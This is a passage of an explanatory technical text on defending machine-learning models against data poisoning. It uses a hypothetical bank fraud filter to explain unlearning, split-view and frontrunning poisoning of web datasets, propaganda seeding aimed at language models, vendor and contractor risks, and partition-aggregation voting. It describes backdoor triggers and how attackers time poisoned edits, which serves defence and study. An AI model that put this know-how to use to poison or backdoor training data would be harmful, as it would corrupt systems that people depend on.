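The bank also cannot undo the poisoning by subtracting the changes that the poisoned records made. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which starts at 0, and each record moves it halfway towards that record's target. A poisoned record with a target of 10 moves it to 5, and a clean record with a target of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the poisoned record's change of 5 gives −1.5, but training on the clean record alone would have given 1. The results differ because the poisoned record also changed the starting point for the clean one. In a real model, the same thing happens with billions of parameters and many thousands of records.

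Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular records from a model without retraining on all the other data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes one exact method, which divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To remove a record, only the model that used it has to be retrained.

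The bank would have less to retrain if it put all of each sender's records in the same group. The contractor's 600 labels would then affect only one of the ten models, whereas spreading records at random would put some of those labels in every group, and the bank would have to retrain all ten. Grouping by sender would also mean that the contractor's account could sway only one vote in ten while the theft went unnoticed. The NSA and its partners similarly recommend combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them.

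An attacker with many accounts could still reach every group. If they spread 250 poisoned records evenly over ten groups, each model would learn from 25, which might still be enough for a backdoor. The bank would also have to run all ten models, each trained on about a tenth of the data, on every message.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model directly, for example by training it to perform worse on the records to be removed. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. The bank should therefore not rely on an approximate method's apparent success when deciding whether to put a poisoned filter back into service.

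Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, as it did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but a bank that doesn't know the trigger might think the model is repaired when the backdoor is only dormant. Since the bank already fine-tunes a new model every month, one more run on the corrected snapshot adds little work. If a company found the poison in the data used for a large model's original training, starting again could mean repeating months of work.

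## What protection remains when the source itself is untrustworthy?

The bank can retrain its filter once it knows which records are poisoned, but it may have little reason to suspect a partner it trusts. Suppose the telephone company delivers its usual 333 records. Its program connects through mutual TLS, presents a token that only lets it add new records to its own feed, and signs the file. The signature matches, the delivery is within the rate limit, and every record fits the schema. Ten records are scams that contain the phrase "ref. blue heron" and carry the suggested label "legitimate". If this happens on 25 days in a month, 250 poisoned records reach the quarantine store without failing an access check.

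Several different events at the telephone company could produce the same delivery.

| What happened at the partner | Why the bank's checks pass | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changed the database before the program signed the file | The signature covers the changed records | The partner's security staff |
| An employee took a bribe and added the records | The partner's own program sent them with its own key | The partner's managers or auditors |
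| Fraudsters submitted the records through the partner's public reporting page | The partner passed on exactly what it received | Anyone who compares the reports with another source |

The bank sees the same file in each case, so it has to judge the records by evidence that the partner doesn't control.

### Data from trusted companies

Engineers often check a partner's data less carefully than a customer's. *API10:2023 — Unsafe Consumption of APIs*, from OWASP's list of API risks, warns that developers tend to trust data from other companies' APIs more than data from users, especially if the company is well known. Cloudflare points out that attackers who realise this may target the other company's service instead of the API that receives its data.

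In one of OWASP's examples, an API sends a business address to an outside service and stores the details that come back. An attacker registers a business with that service and hides a database command in the business's details. He then enters the business into the API, which fetches the command and passes it to its own database. He doesn't have to break into the outside service, because it accepts his registration like any other. The fraudsters who use the telephone company's reporting page don't have to break in either.

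OWASP advises companies to assess a supplier's API security before connecting to it, encrypt the connection, and validate everything the supplier returns. It also recommends time limits, limits on the resources spent on each response, and a list of approved addresses for redirects. If the bank collects files from the partner's server, an intruder on that server could redirect the bank's program to another site. A program that follows every redirect might then send confidential data to the attacker.

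This advice mainly protects the bank's servers and data. It does little against poisoning, because a program that removes dangerous commands would not remove ordinary text such as "ref. blue heron".

### Content that changes after a dataset lists its address

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can poison a dataset without contacting the people who publish it or train on it. It introduced split-view poisoning, in which the attacker buys expired domains listed in an image dataset and replaces the pictures.

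The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked the prices of those that had expired. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05 per cent. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of the images in COYO-700M for less than $1,000 even on the day it was released, because the publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses and some domains had already expired.

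To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests they received. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images, so nobody's training data changed.

They also tested whether controlling only the images would be enough, since an attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions in the published list. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as sexual content, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

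If a dataset's publisher includes a hash of each original image, users can reject a later replacement, but only if their download program checks the hash. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could verify them.

Strict hashes also discard many harmless images, because websites resize and compress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of them. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

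### Edits timed to precede a snapshot

The other attack in the study, frontrunning poisoning, needs only brief control of a page. Wikipedia forbids automated programs to copy its live site for training data and publishes complete snapshots instead. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a false edit before they do, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

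At the time of the study, Wikipedia started a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, which took nearly a day. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach a particular article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the program reached the article last time − start of last snapshot)

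If a program copied an article 5 hours and 20 minutes into the last Wikipedia snapshot, it would probably copy that article at about the same point in the next one. Wikipedia didn't publish the exact times, but the researchers could work them out by checking which edits each snapshot included. Most of their predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

They then compared these predictions with 18 months of edit history. About 32 per cent of reversals had taken more than an hour, which would be long enough for many well-timed edits to enter a snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

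These figures are estimates, because the researchers made no edits. They expected blocks on accounts and addresses to keep a real attacker well below the estimates. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could return to an important article several times. Since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant some backdoors, an attacker would need only a tiny fraction of the 6.5 per cent.

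A review delay makes the attack harder. Wikipedia could copy each article, wait, and then apply any corrections made in the meantime. Those corrections must come from trusted moderators, or an attacker could use the wait to delete accurate text. According to Carlini and colleagues, extending the review time from five minutes to a day would let editors reverse 90 per cent of bad edits instead of 50 per cent. Copying the articles in random order would also help, because an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much longer to be sure the snapshot included it.

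The bank has a similar problem if senders know when its snapshot builder runs. A fraudster could post false reports on the telephone company's public page on the last evening of the month. The company's moderators might delete them the next morning, after the bank had trained its filter on them. The bank can hold the company's records for a week before training on them and remove any that the company withdraws, although the filter will learn about new scams a week later.

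### What has changed since 2023

After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study still had no hashes.

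Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing weakness before the study came out. In its May 2025 guidance, the NSA still described Wikipedia's snapshots as taken twice a month at known times. The agency called both attacks "viable threats" and recommended the same defences as Carlini and colleagues.

### When the original is already poisoned

A hash can show that an image is the one the publisher saw, but it will still match if the image was already poisoned by then. A review delay helps only if a reviewer recognises the bad edit. An edit that reads like ordinary text to a person but teaches a model an unwanted association could remain in place for years.

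General collections of web pages have no agreed original and no trusted editor. The NSA advises organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it until a reliable system of trust exists.

Content credentials are signed metadata that can identify who made an image or recording, what tools they used and how they edited it. The NSA recommends them for tracing data but warns that they can't show whether the content is true. For example, a fraudster could fake a payment notice on his phone and take a screenshot. The credential could correctly show which device took the screenshot and that nobody had edited it since, even though the notice was fake.

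### Organised attempts to seed training data

Some groups publish large amounts of text that seems to be meant for AI systems. The best-known example is the Pravda network, hundreds of automated websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the network's output at more than three million articles a year. The organisation found the sites so hard for people to use that it suspected their main audience was automated software. It calls the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories to influence language models.

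A developer might include the network's articles in training data, so that the model learns their claims, or a chatbot might find them through a live web search and repeat them in its answer. These two effects are hard to separate because most of the public evidence is about what finished chatbots say.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. According to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, a Swiss report on the audit, the chatbots repeated the claims in more than 33 per cent of cases, and seven of them cited specific articles from the network. Such citations suggest live search, because a model relying only on its training can't access the page. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported more citations of this kind.

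The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets had hardly covered. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers each, according to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI attributes this to live search, because a chatbot that looks up an obscure subject may find only the propaganda. The researchers chose subjects where this was likely, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary questions. A smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the Kremlin-aligned network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news article.

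The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. It combined surveys of chatbot use, the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic and the share of answers that Russian sources had influenced, so the estimate is rough. The figure also doesn't separate influence through training data from influence through search.

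There is better evidence that propagandists want to influence training. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, UK and EU sanctions. The documents, first reported by Bloomberg, include plans for copies of Wikipedia and other reference sites designed for AI developers to collect as training data. One plan for Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly targets for influencing AI systems. The documents don't show whether the agency changed any model.

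Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The Czech article also says that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, but this misreads the experiment. Making a model repeat a false claim in answer to ordinary questions is a different task, and many other pages may contradict the claim.

A researcher could look for an effect on training by turning off a chatbot's web search and asking the same questions again. If the false claim disappears, search probably supplied it. If it remains, the model may have learned it from the network, but it could also have learned it from other sites that made the same claim. A stronger test would be to train two small models on datasets that differ only in whether they include the network's articles.

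A search service can block a website at once, and GDI suggests a constantly updated list of sites to exclude. But blocking the same site from future training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. At the ingestion API, the bank can check each record's claimed origin against such a list. This won't catch text that has passed through a more respectable site, and journalists quoted in the Czech article warn that the Pravda network also exploits Wikipedia.

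### Labelling vendors and contractors

Companies often hire labellers through a vendor, which can concentrate control over the data. If the bank's 50 contractors all work through one vendor's website and the vendor sends the results to the bank, an administrator at the vendor could change all 30,000 labels, whereas a stolen contractor account could affect only about 600. The bank's limits on individual contractors would not restrict the administrator.

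Vendors can also leak credentials, as with the upload token that Truffle Security found in a labelling vendor's public dataset in 2026.

Before hiring a vendor, the bank can ask who can change a label after a contractor submits it, whether the vendor keeps the original, and how its contractors and administrators log in. The contract can require the vendor to report a breach within a day, identify its subcontractors and provide its logs during an investigation. The NSA suggests asking data suppliers to describe how they filter out malicious material and to show test results. These details are more useful than a general promise that the data is clean, although a vendor that passes every test can still be breached later.

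The bank can also have several contractors label the same message and take the majority answer. If honest contractors each make mistakes on 5 per cent of messages, independently of one another, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent.

The method also helps against a few dishonest contractors. Suppose 5 of the 50 have agreed to label every scam that imitates a certain charity as "legitimate", and the month's data contains 300 such messages. With one label per message, they will mislabel about 30. If the bank randomly assigns three contractors to each message, the dishonest ones can outvote the honest ones only when at least two of them receive the same message. This will happen to about seven messages, so the errors fall by about three-quarters. With ten dishonest contractors, the errors would fall by only about half, from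 60 to 29.

Having three contractors label every message would triple the cost of labelling. The bank could instead do this only for messages that imitate well-known organisations. For the 300 charity messages, this would mean 600 extra labels, an increase of 2 per cent. The bank must not tell contractors which messages others are also labelling, because a dishonest contractor could label those correctly and poison the rest.

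These calculations assume that contractors label messages independently. If many of them paste the messages into the same chatbot, they may all make the same mistake. An intruder in the vendor's system could also change all three labels at once. For sensitive messages, the bank should therefore take labels from at least two vendors. Overlapping labels can't stop clean-label poisoning, because the labels are already correct.

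### Agreement between independent sources

Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar rule for web data, under which a developer trusts an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. The bank could apply this rule to the partner's feed by accepting a record only if the bank's own customers or contractors have seen a similar message and given it the same label.

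Suppose 6,000 of the partner's 10,000 monthly records pass this test. The other 4,000 may include poisoned records, but also the first examples of new scams, which are probably the main reason the bank wants the feed. The bank can send all 4,000 to its contractors, who would need about 11 hours to label them at ten seconds each. The partner would then have no control over the final labels of those records.

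Sources that appear independent may all rely on the same original. Lautman describes a free map dataset, Natural Earth, that lists occupied Crimea as Russian territory. Thousands of websites and applications use the dataset, and their maps agree because they copied the same entry. A developer who counted them as separate sources would badly overestimate the evidence for it. The bank should therefore ask where each source gets its data and count sources with a common origin as one.

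An attacker can also make the sources agree on a wrong label. A fraudster could send a message to many of the bank's customers and report it as legitimate through the telephone company, but the honest customers would probably label it "fraudulent". To make the sources agree, he would also need to control accounts at the bank or write a message that deceives its customers.

### Testing each source separately

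The bank can adapt trial retraining to test a whole source by training one model on all the data and another without that source. Neither the trusted test messages nor their labels should come from the source being tested.

Staff can also read the recent customer messages on which the two models disagree, as in the recovery from a stolen contractor account. If the model trained with the partner's data accepts a group of similar payment requests that the other model rejects, the partner's records are an obvious place to look for the cause.

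The bank has only a few large sources, so the extra training is practical. It can't train a separate comparison model for each of its 20,000 customers.

### Partition aggregation

The bank can limit how much any source affects the answer without having to identify the bad ones. A cap suited to customers, however, would discard almost all of the partner's feed. Partition aggregation is an alternative that trains separate models on separate groups of records and combines their predictions by vote, like the unlearning method of Bourtoule and colleagues.

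*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves how many poisoned records a system can tolerate when it trains a separate model on each group of records and the models vote. The method assigns each record to a group by a hash of its contents, so adding or removing one record affects only one group and therefore at most one vote. Changing a record counts as removing the old version and adding a new one, which may affect two groups.

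The bank could adapt the method by assigning senders, instead of individual records, to groups. Suppose it has 50 models, and on a particular message 40 vote "fraudulent" and 10 vote "legitimate". If an attacker corrupts 14 groups, the worst outcome is that 14 models switch from "fraudulent" to "legitimate":

40 − 14 = 26 votes for "fraudulent"

10 + 14 = 24 votes for "legitimate"

The answer stays the same however many poisoned records those 14 groups contain. With 15 corrupted groups, the vote could be tied at 25 each. In general, if the winning answer has a votes and the other has b, the number of corrupted groups that the system can certainly tolerate is

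(a − b − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

Subtracting one allows for a tie that goes to the wrong answer. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the models vote on each message. For example, a vote of 27 to 23 can withstand only one corrupted group. The guarantee is only that poisoning won't change the answer, which may be wrong even when all the models are clean.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't cause errors in models trained without poisoned data. Models whose groups contain the phrase "ref. blue heron" might learn to treat it as a sign of a legitimate message, but the other models won't have learned that association.

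### How to group the senders

The partner telephone company's 10,000 records make up a tenth of the training data, but if grouping by sender puts them all in one group, a breach at the company can change only 1 vote in 50. If the 50 contractors all work for one vendor, the bank should also put their labels in a single group, because an intruder at the vendor could otherwise corrupt most of the groups.

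The 60,000 customer records would then be split among the other 48 models, about 1,250 each. The contractors' labels are probably the most accurate, but together with the partner's records they would determine only 2 of the 50 votes. The bank would be protected from its large suppliers but would lose much of the benefit of their data.

The groups must also remain separate during training. If one contractor checks customers' labels in every group, that contractor can influence all 50 models. Levine and Feizi corrected a standard training program that calculated average image brightness and contrast across the whole dataset, because those averages would have let records in one group affect the others. They also kept the record order and random seeds constant, since the proof requires each group to produce the same model every time.

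An attacker with many accounts can exceed the limit. If the bank assigned 84 fraudulent accounts to 50 groups at random, they would reach about 41 groups, compared with 14 in the example. At three records per account, each affected model would receive about six poisoned records, which may be too few for a backdoor, but the guarantee would no longer apply. Partition aggregation therefore works best when the attacker controls one large source, and the bank still needs identity checks to limit the number of accounts.

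### The cost in accuracy and computing

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it is usually less accurate than one trained on everything. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For attacks that change only labels, they also tested a version in which every model can learn from all the images but uses only its own group's labels.

| Test data and attack | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images |
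|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, records added or removed | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, records added or removed | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or removed | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or removed | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or removed | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

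The last column counts only images that the system classifies correctly. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the system classified fewer than half correctly even without an attack, so no level of protection could cover half the images.

The method can divide training examples of digits among thousands of models because a model needs only a few examples to recognise digits. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes more generally that if a model needs n clean records to make an accurate prediction, the number of poisoned records a dataset of N records can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, no defence can do much better than partition aggregation with a learner that needs as few records as possible. The bank could therefore improve its protection by starting from a model that learns to detect fraud from fewer examples.

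The label-only version suits the contractors because the bank chooses the messages they label. It would not suit the partner's feed or customers' reports, where an attacker may also control the text.

Training 50 models takes more computation than training one, but not 50 times more, because each record goes to only one model. On a single GPU, training 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total, and training 1,000 took about five hours. The extra computation when the system is in use is harder to avoid, because all 50 models must process every message. Adapters would let the bank store one copy of the original model and 50 small sets of changes, but it would still have to run the model with each adapter.

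### Large generative models

Partition aggregation doesn't readily extend to large language models. If a developer split a model's original training data into 50 groups, they would get 50 weaker models and have to run all of them for every answer.

Voting is also harder when there are no fixed labels. Two models can give the same correct advice in different words, so a simple count might treat them as disagreeing. The developer could have the models vote on one token at a time, but each chosen token affects the next choice, so a guarantee for a complete answer would have to hold at every step. In an answer of 300 tokens, a single close vote could let an attacker change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

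Fine-tuning avoids the first cost because all 50 models can start from the same large model. But if that model already contains a backdoor, every copy inherits it and the vote offers no protection against it. The bank's filter has the same weakness. Voting on its answers is simple because it only chooses between "fraudulent" and "legitimate", but the guarantee covers only the records the bank used for fine-tuning.
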